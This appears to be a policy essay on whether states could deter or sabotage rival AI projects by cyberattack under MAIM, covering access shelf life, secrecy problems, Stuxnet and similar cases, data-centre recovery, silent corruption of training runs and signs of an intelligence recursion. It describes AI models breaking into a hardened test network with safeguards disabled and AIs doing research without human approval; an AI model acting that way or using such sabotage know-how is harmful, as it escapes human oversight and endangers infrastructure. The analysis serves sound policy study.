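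Max Smeets, who studies military cyber operations, argues in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyberweapons become obsolete faster than conventional weapons and in a different way. How long one lasts depends on the flaw it exploits, the access it relies on and the damaging program it delivers, and on who the attacker and defender are. He concludes that these short lives favour great powers and that cyber programmes need to be funded differently. A cyber command has to keep paying for new access for as long as it wants to threaten the target, whereas a missile only needs maintenance once a government has bought it.

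General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, said in January 2019 that its capabilities "rarely last 6 months, let alone 6 years". He compared them with guided bombs, which stay useful for perhaps five to fifteen years. Vice Admiral Heidi Berg, who commands the US Navy's cyber forces, warned in September 2026 that the cyber "magazine", or ammunition store, empties fast. Unlike a ship's magazine, a cyber command's stock shrinks even if it never attacks anyone. This must worsen the shortage that Otto reported the same month, because some of the people who could prepare attacks on new targets have to replace the attacks that no longer work on old ones.

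Other evidence suggests that attack tools and access can last much longer. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, studied more than 200 software flaws unknown to the software's makers. They found in 2017 that such a flaw and the program that exploited it lasted 6.9 years on average. Volt Typhoon had access to some American networks for at least five years. These figures are compatible with Nakasone's, because a flaw can survive in the world's software long after one target has replaced the machine that contained it. A small water company may also replace its machines much less often than an AI developer does. Nakasone had a reason to stress how quickly his tools wore out, since he was asking Congress to fund new ones. But an AI data centre is probably more like the targets he had in mind than like a water company.

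### How long a stock of accesses lasts

If each access to a rival's data centre had a 90 per cent chance of surviving any given month, it would have about a 28 per cent chance (0.9¹²) of surviving a year. A command that relied on one access would therefore probably have lost it if the order to attack came a year later.

Ten accesses are much better than one if they fail independently. Each has a 72 per cent chance of failing within the year, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.72^10, or about 4 per cent. The command has about a 96 per cent chance that at least one still works after a year.

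In practice the accesses would not be fully independent, because the developer could end them all at once by moving the project to a new building, rebuilding its software or cutting the data centre off from outside networks. If there is a 30 per cent chance of such a change during the year, the command's chance falls to 0.7 × 0.96, or about 67 per cent. Adding more accesses of the same kind could not raise it above 70 per cent. A threat this unreliable might not be enough for denial. The government in the earlier example, which valued success at 100 units, would still expect to gain about 6 units by going ahead.

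These figures depend heavily on the monthly rate. If only one access in ten lasted six months, which is closer to what Nakasone described, the command would have very little access left by the end of the year.

| Still working after one year | If 90% survive each month | If 10% survive six months |
|---|---|---|
| A single access | 28% | 1% |
| At least one of ten independent accesses | 96% | 10% |
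| At least one of ten, with a 30% chance of a change that ends them all | 67% | 7% |

The table assumes that the command does not replace the accesses it loses. At the more favourable rate, it could keep its stock at ten by gaining about one new access a month. But each attempt gives the rival another chance to notice, and a security team that finds one intrusion will look for others.

A command also can't easily put off preparing an attack until it needs one. Borghard and Lonergan think that states have very little ability to build new access during a crisis, and that a government may be able to reach only minor targets when it wants to hit an important one. They cite Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, who recalled that Cyber Command's planners in 2009 and 2010 reckoned the first 90 per cent of reconnaissance, defence and attack was the same work of finding a target and pinning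 it down. A command that wanted to stop an intelligence recursion would have to do most of that work before anyone knew whether the recursion would happen. Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which might leave time for a late start, but the rival would presumably be guarding the project most closely by then.

### The secrecy problem

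A cyber command has to publicise its threat to deter an opponent, but the attack needs secrecy to work. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses this problem for what it calls clandestine capabilities, which may not work at all once an opponent learns about them. It introduces the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the country is attacked with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about the machine, so it fails to deter the attack that sets it off. Unlike a cyberattack, the machine did not need secrecy to work, so the Soviet Union could have announced it without making it less effective.

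A government with a prepared attack can keep it secret, but then the rival has no particular reason to hold back. If the government says it has the attack without proving it, the rival may take the claim for a bluff. If it offers proof, the rival can use that proof to repair the flaw the attack exploits.

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. They argue that any description detailed enough to convince the target would also let it defeat the attack. The target cannot credibly promise to leave the flaw the attack relies on unrepaired once it knows where the flaw is. Japan faced a milder version in 1941, when it could not use the planned attack on Pearl Harbor as a threat because the United States would have dispersed its fleet. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and software companies repaired the flaws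 it used within weeks of its discovery. By contrast, Soviet leaders could parade nuclear missiles through Red Square because knowing about the missiles did not help the Americans stop them. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyberattacks are much more useful for winning a conflict than for warning an opponent.

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that requires no sacrifice to make and that nobody can verify. In the model of cyber deterrence by Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), a government can signal its abilities only in this way. Real governments can signal somewhat more, partly because secrecy obstructs only one part of a threat. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, lists what coercion requires: the state must make clear what it wants and what will follow defiance, it must have both the ability and the will to act, and the harm to the target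 must exceed what the target would gain by defying it. A government can publish its red line, and show by its conduct elsewhere that it is willing to act, without exposing any access it has to the target's systems, but it has trouble showing that the attack would work.

The problem is worse for MAIM because its covert sabotage relies on developers blaming bad luck when their training runs fail. If a government announces that it can spoil training runs, developers will have a better explanation and will start looking for intruders after every failure. The government will therefore struggle to threaten a project openly and also sabotage it without being suspected.

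Secrecy also causes problems inside the government. The Pentagon gives few officials access to each of its most sensitive programmes, and Green and Long report that secret weapons sometimes appear even in classified war games as what one American organiser called "magic pixie dust". The players know only that the weapons exist and have to trust that they will work. James Holmes of the Naval War College writes in *Article Review 145* (2020) that a weapon may perform badly or not at all if it is too secret for anyone to practise with under realistic conditions. A command can rehearse on a copy of a data centre, but it cannot be sure that the copy is accurate. A president deciding whether to rely on the attack might therefore have little evidence that it will work beyond the assurances of those who prepared it.

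### What a state can afford to reveal

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state can sometimes gain by revealing a secret capability. In their view, it can do so more readily when it has other ways of doing the same job and the rival would need years to repair the weakness. It should hide a unique capability that the rival could easily counter.

Green and Long's main evidence comes from the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track the submarines very well. It kept this secret because it had no equally good source of warning and expected that the Soviets could make their submarines harder to find. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy officer, then gave the secret away. The Soviets developed longer-range missiles and kept their submarines nearer home, where they could protect them, and the United States took years to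 recover some of its ability to track them. In the 1980s American admirals discussed this ability much more openly, including before Congress, because they had come to believe that the Soviet Union would have great trouble building quiet submarines even if it knew why it needed them. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the task was too difficult.

By these criteria, access to an AI data centre is a poor thing to reveal. The rival has only a few very large sites to search, plenty of money and skilled engineers, and an urgent reason to use them. Cyber Command might have few other ways of reaching the same machines. An attack that exploited a weakness in heavy equipment would be safer to disclose, because the developer might need months to replace the equipment. The developer could still add protection around it in the meantime, though. A state with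 many independent accesses could lose one and still attack through the others, but revealing one might prompt the kind of shared change described in the worked example.

In International Security's podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explained that revealing a capability during a crisis usually gains little. The rival may back down, fix the weaknesses it has learned about and return to the dispute two years later. Under MAIM, a government could show a rival that it had access, win a halt to the project and then have no threat left when work resumed. It would have to turn the halt into something more durable, such as an agreement with inspections, before the rival finished its repairs. Long thinks revelation is more useful in long peacetime competitions, where it can change what a rival chooses to build. A developer might respond by spending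 more on security or spreading its processors over more sites, which would slow the project a little but also make it harder to stop.

Holmes suggests that a state could also reveal what it can do while hiding the technical data on how it does it. Green and Long give the example of American stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when the Pentagon apparently let the Soviets learn that the technology worked but fed them false information about how. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency could find no Soviet countermeasure. This approach would be harder with data centres, because a developer who believes that an attack has been prepared can search the data centre without knowing what the intruder has done there. The Soviets could not make a stealth bomber visible by checking their own equipment.

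A state could also sacrifice one method to signal that it has others. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that this would hint at the size of the remaining arsenal, and that giving up something valuable would show resolve. The sacrifice is smaller than it looks, because the access would probably have expired within six months anyway. Borghard and Lonergan's evidence on shelf life supports this point, although their article is about escalation and they do not offer it as a solution to the secrecy problem. The small warning attack that Hendrycks and Khoja favour would work in much the same way. But the demonstration proves only that the state had one working method. The rival still has to guess whether the state has another, and its engineers will now be looking for it.

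Disclosure also risks helping third parties acquire the technology. *Correspondence* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog's reply to Green and Long, refers in its subtitle to these "technological diffusion risks". Cyberattacks are especially easy to copy. After the Shadow Brokers released their collection, North Korean hackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, which did billions of dollars of damage in 2017.

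Gartzke and Lindsay allow two exceptions to their pessimism. A reputation for skill may discourage serious challenges in general or make opponents somewhat paranoid, and they think the United States probably gained a little of this benefit from Stuxnet and the Snowden leaks. A specific threat can also work when the target has to decide before it can repair the flaw. This would help in a crisis of a few days but much less against an AI project that takes months. Paranoia may be more useful against such a project, because developers who suspect sabotage might pause a training run to search their systems. That would delay the project without an attack, but probably only by weeks, and the search could close off the access needed to carry out the threat.

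### The Russian grid and the Geneva meeting

In June 2019 David Sanger and Nicole Perlroth reported in the New York Times that the United States had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's electric power grid. American operators had been probing the grid since at least 2012. Officials described the newer work as more aggressive, and as partly a warning to President Putin and partly preparation for a conflict. National Security Council officials told the newspaper that they had no security concerns about the details it planned to publish. The reporters took this as a possible sign that the United States wanted Russia to notice some of the intrusions.

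If so, the disclosure followed Green and Long's advice quite closely. It revealed that the access existed but not where, and Russia's grid is so large and varied that a complete search would have taken a long time. A data centre operator could search one site much faster. The message was also poorly coordinated. President Trump called the article a "virtual act of Treason" and said it was untrue, while some officials told the newspaper they did not think he had received a detailed briefing on the operation. A Russian analyst could reasonably have wondered whether the president would order an attack he did not seem to know about.

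The warning had no clear effect on Russian behaviour. It did not prevent spying, since Russian intelligence broke into many American government networks the following year in the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Russia did not black out American cities, but it had not done so before 2019 either. There is no public evidence of whether Russian engineers found the code or how long it lasted.

At a private meeting with an American delegation in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan, according to an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report. Their remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission that China was behind Volt Typhoon and as a warning about Taiwan.

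China gave up very little by alluding to Volt Typhoon, because the campaign was already public. American officials also did not have to take China's word that it had access, since their own investigators had found it. They could not be certain that they had found all of it, and China did not have to say what remained. A partly discovered campaign may therefore make a better threat than one that is completely secret or announced in detail. However, a sensible command would not plan on this, because it cannot control how much of its work the other side will find.

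The method would also be less effective against an AI project. Volt Typhoon's targets belonged to many organisations, some of them small and poor, so removing every intruder was slow. A frontier AI developer has much more at stake in each building and could afford to replace suspect machines. The Geneva remarks are better evidence that governments can communicate such a threat than that the threat changes decisions. Nothing public suggests that the United States reduced its support for Taiwan because of what its officials heard.

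### AI that finds flaws and AI that repairs them

Most of this literature dates from before AI could find serious flaws on its own. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

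The test conditions favoured the attacker. No defenders were responding to the models, and an error in the setup gave them extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, though a military command would not need to leave them on either. A prepared attack on a data centre would have to get past people looking for intruders and then stay hidden, perhaps for years. Still, the models found previously unknown ways through a hardened network for less than a good consultant's hourly fee.

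The owner of a data centre could use the same models to search it, with some advantages over an outsider: it has complete records of its own systems and can search as often as it likes without worrying about being caught. But finding a flaw only helps the owner if somebody repairs it, and large organisations put repairs off. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defences, said in September that decades of delayed maintenance had left its networks in "potential peril" for the AI age (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). An AI developer has newer equipment and can probably act faster, though it too may hesitate to halt a training run for a repair.

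Armed forces are adopting AI for both attack and defence. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes a programme that began in April with a few roles and now covers running, defending and attacking networks. The commander says that humans still check all the work. Fabian's *IDF says thousands of cyberattacks on critical systems foiled* quotes the head of the Israeli military's Cyber Defence Division, identified only by an initial, calling offensive AI a "historic force multiplier". He also said that thousands of attempts against Israeli military operations and secrets had failed over three years. Defenders tend to announce their successes, and he did not specify the systems, so his remarks do not establish whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more.

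AI is likely to shorten both the time a command's access to a target lasts and the time it takes to gain new access, and the ratio between the two matters more than either alone. Suppose an access lasts ten months on average, as it would if 90 per cent survived each month, and the command needs ten months to replace it. Over the long run, the command has access half the time, or 10 ÷ (10 + 10). If AI helps only the defender and cuts the average life of an access to about three and a third months, the share drops to 25 per cent. If AI also lets the command regain access in ten days, the share rises to about 91 per cent. A command that can regain access quickly does not need a large stock of accesses and can worry less about the routine changes that make them expire.

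Whether a command could get back in so quickly depends on who has the better AI. The target of MAIM is by definition a leading AI project, which may have models that its rivals lack and enough processors to run many copies of them. Its defences could therefore improve as the project becomes more alarming, and the attack would be least reliable when the rival most wanted to use it. But the attacker needs only one flaw that the developer has missed, and a model a few months behind the best might find it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that developers neglect security to stay ahead. This hardly applies to searches that cost $168 a run, but it may still hold for repairs that require the developer to replace hardware or stop work.

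AI also changes what a state can safely reveal. The institute published its result without giving up access to anyone's real network, and a government could similarly show that its models can break into hardened systems, without revealing a flaw in the rival's data centre. In Green and Long's terms, it would be showing an ability that it can use repeatedly and that the rival cannot remove with a single repair. A sceptical rival could then use its own models to test its data centre, judge the threat, and repair any flaws it found.

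## What disabling a data centre would do to an AI project

If a cyber command still has access when ordered to attack, and the attack works as planned, the rival's AI project could lose anything from a few minutes to more than a year. The attack might interrupt the work, destroy data, quietly degrade a model in training or do lasting physical damage. These effects differ greatly in how soon the developer would notice them and how long recovery would take.

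| Effect | Would the developer notice? | Likely recovery time | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary interruption | At once | Minutes to days, once the machines can run | Frequent accidental failures in training runs |
| Loss of data | Usually soon | Hours if a good copy survives, otherwise up to the length of the run | Sabotage of other organisations |
| Silent degradation of a model | Perhaps not for weeks | The time needed to repeat all training since the damage began | Faulty processors, simulated faults and one old sabotage program |
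| Lasting physical damage | At once, though perhaps not the cause | Months to years | Stuxnet |

The recovery times are rough estimates, because there is no public account of a state's cyberattack on a large training run.

### Why an interruption may achieve little

Training runs often stop. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days. Maintenance and other planned changes caused 47 of the stops. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Yet *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the run spent over 90 per cent of its time on useful training, and that staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the other stops. *FailBench* (2026), which compares recovery methods, describes failure at this scale as "routine rather than exceptional".

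Developers have since become better at recovering. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97 per cent of the time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can save a checkpoint after every training step while slowing training by less than 1 per cent. A step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's largest runs, so a developer that saved this often would lose less than a minute of completed training if the run suddenly stopped.

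Larger clusters have more frequent failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that a Meta cluster with 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting all the machines takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, for training. Meta therefore divided the cluster into groups that each train a full copy of the model and regularly combine their results. When a machine fails, only its group has to restart. This cut the interruption to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 per cent.

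If an attacker doubled the failure rate to one every 9 minutes, a cluster that needed 10 minutes to restart would get nothing done, while one that stalled for only 3 minutes would still train two-thirds of the time. A developer that upgraded its cluster to recover faster, only to save money, could therefore also reduce the effect of a prepared attack.

But accidental failures are an imperfect guide to attacks. They usually begin with one machine, whereas an attacker could stop every machine at once and stop them again after each restart. The developer might also keep everything switched off until it had found the intruder. An interruption that software could otherwise repair in minutes might therefore last for days or weeks.

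### One site or all five

Even a long outage does limited damage if it affects only part of a project's computing. Suppose a developer spreads its computing evenly over five sites and an attack disables one of them for 30 days. The project loses a fifth of its computing for that time, so it finishes about 30 ÷ 5 = 6 days late. If the attack disables all five sites, the project loses the full 30 days.

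The larger delay requires working access to all five sites at once. If the command had a 67 per cent chance of reaching each site, and the chances were independent, it would reach all five only about 14 per cent of the time (0.67⁵). The chance would be higher if the sites used the same software, since one method might then work at all of them.

The example assumes that four sites can carry on without the fifth. If a project's software needed every machine, work would stop at every site until engineers reconfigured the software. Meta's newer method comes close to what the example assumes, because its cluster spans several neighbouring buildings and each group of processors is within a single building. But Salpekar and colleagues were mainly concerned with failures of single machines, and losing a whole building would be a harsher test.

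If the damaged site never reopened, the delay would depend on how much of the run remained. With 60 days left, the other four sites would need 75 days to finish the work planned for five, so the project would finish 15 days late.

These delays are short compared with what MAIM needs. In Delaney's forecast, China sets American AI projects back by at least six months. That would take six 30-day blackouts of all five sites, or thirty that each hit one site. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, question whether a state could keep repeating its sabotage, since it would use up its methods while the target strengthened its defences. A delay lowers the rival's chance of success only if the saboteur uses the time, for instance to catch up or to negotiate.

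Much of what a project has achieved would also survive the loss of a data centre. A developer can keep copies of its finished models elsewhere, and its researchers still know how they trained them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that algorithms and chips would go on improving under MAIM until developers could move past the present frontier without very large data centres. They expect sabotage to slow AI progress for a while but not to halt it permanently. Barnett and Scher argue that a large training run may be fairly easy to sabotage, but that a rival might not notice a small amount of further training on an existing model.

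An intelligence recursion would be more vulnerable than this further training, because it depends on keeping a great many AIs running. But if one site in five failed, about four-fifths of the AIs could keep running, and the rest could resume from their saved work when the site reopened.

### Lost data and corrupted models

If an attack erased every checkpoint on the fiftieth day of a run, the developer would lose 50 days of training, but a single surviving copy would prevent this. Wan and colleagues describe spreading backups across groups of machines so that one failure cannot destroy them all, and a developer can also keep a copy off the network. Russia's destruction of data in Ukrainian government systems shows that states can do this kind of damage, though there is no public case of a state wiping out an AI model.

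With silent degradation, the run continues but produces a worse model. The developer may lose months and a lot of money before noticing. Checkpoints help less because any saved after the degradation began contain the damage too. If it began on day 20 and the developer discovered it on day 50, the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from day 20, if it had kept one, and repeat 30 days of work.

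Most of the evidence comes from faulty processors, which sometimes produce wrong results without warning. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared identical models trained on sound machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. In the main phase of training, the usual measure of progress was much the same on both, although the numbers that made up the models drifted apart. During further training for particular tasks, most of the faulty machines did about as well as the sound ones. On a few, the measure jumped suddenly, and in some cases the errors ruined the model.

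This is only limited evidence that silent sabotage would work. Training can reach many different sets of numbers that work about equally well, so drift does not necessarily harm the model. The worst errors also caused jumps that a developer would probably notice. To sabotage training silently, an attacker would have to cause errors large enough to matter but small enough to escape attention, and experiments with accidental faults cannot show how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

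Developers are also getting better at catching such errors. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, introduced faults into fairly small models and found that detecting a suspicious update and repeating the latest step largely repaired the harm. In *TrainSDC* (2026), heavy corruption wrecked unprotected training, while protected training finished close to normal. In tests with lighter corruption, the protection increased computing by about 2 per cent for one model and 7 per cent for another. An attacker who knew about such protection might still get round it.

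Finding the source of an error takes longer in a large cluster. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible. Wan and colleagues warn that when machines combine their results, one machine's bad result can corrupt the whole model, which also makes the error harder to trace.

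The closest precedent for doing this deliberately is Fast16, a program that the security company SentinelOne uncovered. Paganini (2026), in *Fast16*, dates its use to 2005. The program altered the results of software for high-precision calculations and physical simulations, which could cause anything from faulty research to badly damaged equipment. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, writes that it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that its target was Iran. The case shows that a state was willing to falsify a rival's scientific computing 20 years ago, but not that this delayed the rival's work.

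### Stuxnet and Iran's centrifuges

Stuxnet, the best-documented cyber sabotage of a strategic programme, physically broke centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while hiding its presence from the operators. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that increase the share of the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Stuxnet's makers apparently wanted to set back Iran's nuclear programme without a war and to leave Iranian engineers unsure why their machines kept failing.

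In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) drew on international inspectors' reports and thought the Stuxnet cyberattack a reasonable explanation for the damage, but could not rule out poor manufacturing. Up to a tenth of Iran's centrifuges broke every year in normal use, so the plant seems to have suffered about a year's breakage in a few months. The usual breakage also made the attack harder to notice. They thought the attack failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge quickly, but may have succeeded for a time if the goal was a limited setback that was hard to detect.

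Iran's output of low-enriched uranium, which it could enrich further for a bomb, rose during the months when the centrifuges broke. Output then held steady, although Iran had to feed in proportionally more uranium. According to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a summary of a Washington Post report, hundreds of replacement centrifuges arrived even though sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment. In August 2010, six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in the worst-hit part of the plant were still idle. By November, Iran had about 1,000 more centrifuges at work across the plant, though it briefly halted enrichment that month without explaining why.

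Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused range from almost nothing to three years. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, put it at two to three years, according to O'Reilly's *Strategic Cyber Effects*. Some Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. CBS News reported that a February 2011 draft report by Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Iran's PressTV quoted only the part about the build-up. Iran Times pointed out that the report also called the effect "significant" and said that Iran had shut down many groups of centrifuges for months.

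Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, thought that Stuxnet had at best caused a "temporary slow-down" in enrichment. Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that it may even have helped Iran on balance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, her reasons were that Iran began to protect its nuclear sites more carefully, and that the rest of the world believed the programme had suffered a major setback and let it progress quietly.

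Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, so Stuxnet did not stop enrichment. But the stock might have grown faster without the attack, as Barzashka accepts. The longest estimates of the delay come from American officials, who had some reason to judge the operation a success. The inspectors' figures fit a delay of months better than one of years.

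Like Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, an AI data centre contains thousands of expensive machines that often fail without sabotage, and what they have produced survives when they break. Iran kept the uranium it had already enriched, much as a developer keeps its checkpoints. But centrifuges spin so fast that they can tear themselves apart, and no publicly known cyberattack has broken as large a share of a data centre's processors as Stuxnet broke of Natanz's centrifuges. A delay of a few months also made little difference to a nuclear programme that had already lasted decades, but it could matter a good deal between two AI developers who were only months apart.

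Damage to a project's supply of new machines can last longer than damage to the machines it already has. In July 2020 an explosion at Natanz wrecked Iran's main centre for mass-producing advanced centrifuges. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Iran Suffer a Nuclear Setback?* gives estimates that this delayed thousands of centrifuges by up to two years. The equivalent for AI would be an attack on chip factories, but these supply customers around the world, so the attack might also hurt the attacker's own companies.

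### Harm to banks, hospitals and the power grid

Some AI data centres serve a single developer, and an attack on one would mainly hurt that developer and its customers. Others belong to cloud companies that serve many organisations from the same buildings. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, government websites and messaging apps in several countries for much of a day. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, leading hospitals to postpone operations and airlines to cancel flights. Both were accidents, and engineers could start repairs without an opponent trying to undo them. An attack designed to keep a shared data centre shut for a month could do much more harm, as the long outages after Iran's drone strikes in the Gulf suggest.

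To reduce the danger to civilians, Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large AI data centres far from cities, and to coordinate so that attacks are less likely to hit data centres that only run AI services for consumers. Building far from cities would protect residents from a missile, but it would not help a distant hospital that keeps its records in the data centre.

Sparing ordinary services is also difficult when the same processors can either serve customers or train a model. A developer that lost one of its five sites might switch processors from customer services to research. Customers would then bear most of the loss, and the project's six-day delay might almost disappear.

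Data centres can strain the power grid even in normal use. During the Llama 3 training run, Meta found that demand could jump or fall by tens of megawatts when all the processors started or stopped together. Project Rainier draws far more than that, so a sudden shutdown there would be a much bigger shock to the grid, though it would not necessarily cause a blackout. In July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia using about 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid almost simultaneously, and grid operators kept the power on for everyone else.

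Hendrycks and colleagues include the power stations that supply data centres among the possible targets. Attacking one would be more dangerous to the public than attacking the data centre itself, because many of these stations also supply homes and hospitals. The malware might also spread to organisations that have nothing to do with the project, as NotPetya spread beyond its intended targets. The expected harm to civilians would affect whether the attack was lawful.

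### How easy and how cheap sabotage would be

Hendrycks and colleagues refer to the "relative ease" of sabotaging a destabilising AI project. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, meaning one with clear boundaries and clear tests of success. A powerful state could probably make something at a data centre fail without much trouble, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it plausible that sabotage would halt work at a particular site almost instantly.

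Stopping a whole project is much harder than disabling one data centre, especially if the project has several sites, good backups and engineers who deal with failures every day. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that severe, targeted damage from cyberattacks has been rare even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. Lindsay argued from the Stuxnet case that the complexity of such operations makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people generally think. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that breaking in has become much easier since Stuxnet, but they did not measure how long a target would take to recover.

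Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that some attacks could severely disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout", because they leave few signs and training runs are unpredictable anyway. Fast16 offers some support for this, as it caused no known diplomatic dispute in the about 20 years between its use and its public exposure. But developers are removing some of the unpredictability. Meta can repeat the same stretch of training on different servers and compare the results exactly, which exposes servers that produce wrong results.

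The largest effects would also be the hardest to hide. If five sites shut down for a month, the developer would know at once and its customers soon afterwards. Quietly degrading the project's work might avoid a dispute for as long as the developer blamed its own mistakes, but a slightly worse model might still be good enough to build on. Stuxnet did real damage in secret for perhaps a year. After it was exposed, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation publicly accused "Westerners" of sending a virus to the country's nuclear sites.

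## How a state would decide that a foreign AI project must be stopped

Before ordering any of these attacks, a government would have to conclude that a particular foreign project was too dangerous to leave alone. It would need to know who was running the project, which data centres it used, what the machines there were doing, and how close the work was to the red line. Knowing only some of this might not be enough. An informant could reveal that a laboratory was about to automate its research but not know which of the company's ten sites would do the work, so the government would not know which one to attack. Or a cyber command could have access to the right data centre but be unable to tell what the processors were computing.

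Data centres are easy to detect. Satellites can photograph them under construction, and purchases of chips and electricity indicate how much computing power they will hold. But this is only evidence of what a developer could do. A data centre looks the same from above whether its processors are serving customers or running AI systems that do research.

### Signs of an intelligence recursion

The main red line under MAIM is an intelligence recursion, in which AIs carry out AI research fully autonomously. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that developers already do. Hendrycks gives the example of a fleet of thousands of AIs, which he expects rivals to be able to detect.

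This distinction is hard to apply because it depends on what the humans are doing. Suppose AIs at a laboratory propose and run a thousand experiments a day, and a researcher reads and approves each batch. The work is still AI-assisted. If the researcher gets used to good proposals and starts approving them unread, the work is arguably no longer just AI-assisted, though nobody decided to make that change and the data centre uses as much electricity as before.

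| Possible sign | How a rival might learn of it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres and more electricity use | Satellites, grid records | More customers |
| Large purchases of chips | Suppliers, customs records | A national cloud service |
| Fewer processors for customers | Using the developer's products | A shortage of chips |
| Researchers stop publishing | Public sources, informants | Commercial secrecy |
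| AIs choose and run experiments without human approval | An insider, or access to the developer's systems | A limited trial |

Only unsupervised experiments come close to the red line itself, and a rival would need a spy or an intrusion to see them.

Hendrycks may still be right that a rival would notice. A recursion on the scale he describes would occupy a great many processors for months, and many employees would know about it. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, some of them openly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about doing a decade's research in a year or a month. But a government might see a recursion begin and think little of it if it doubted that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem to doubt this more than their American counterparts do.

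### Why a rival's progress is hard to judge

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that states could watch one another well enough for MAIM to work. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written several books on government secrecy, finds the proposal otherwise compelling and wants its supporters to fix it.

One of Arnold's worries is that states will focus on chips, computing power and data centres because these are fairly easy to count. A better algorithm, a new model design or a more efficient use of data could bring a project closer to superintelligence on the same hardware. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American developers spent on their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said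 they were surprised. The example only partly supports his point, because DeepSeek had been rather open. It had released a preview of a similar model the previous November, and in December it had published a detailed account of the model underlying R1. American analysts could have anticipated much of this without espionage. The surprise was therefore partly a failure of attention, which is easier to fix than secrecy. But a developer close to starting a recursion would be very unlikely to publish its methods in advance.

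A sudden breakthrough could also leave a rival little or no time to act. Arnold doubts that espionage and inspections could keep up with the fastest scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014, in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days.

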